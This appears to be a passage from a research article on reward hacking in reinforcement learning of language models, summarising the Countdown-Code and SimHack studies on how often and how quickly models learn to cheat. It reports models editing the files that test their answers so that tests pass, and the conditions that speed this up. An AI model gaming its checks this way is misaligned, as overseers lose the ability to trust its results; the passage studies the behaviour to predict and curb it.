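The starting rate of cheating can depend on small details of earlier training. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the file that tests its answer. The training reward was 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise, plus a basic reward for formatting. Only two of the eight models trained directly on this reward learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger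 model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat.

After the fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate of one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, to 85% of sampled responses. If its starting rate was one in a thousand, its odds of cheating grew about 5,700-fold. The cap would rule out that much growth only if $L$ were below 8.6. When Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples in a smaller dataset of fixed size, three smaller models started to cheat later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. But Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated, even after fine-tuning on the original contaminated data.

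How often a model hacks at the start also doesn't determine how quickly hacking becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and noted when at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach this point. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per prompt all affected the timing.

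Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and sampling more responses per prompt made it start sooner. The second effect makes sense because training can reinforce a hack only after the model has sampled it. If a model hacks once in a thousand responses, a group of 16 responses contains a hack 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time.

Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to a few runs with a small model and used it to predict when hacking would become dominant in a larger one. Its median prediction was off by about 11%. They also used the simulator to choose the order of the problems, which let them train for nearly twice as long before hacking became dominant, without changing the reward.
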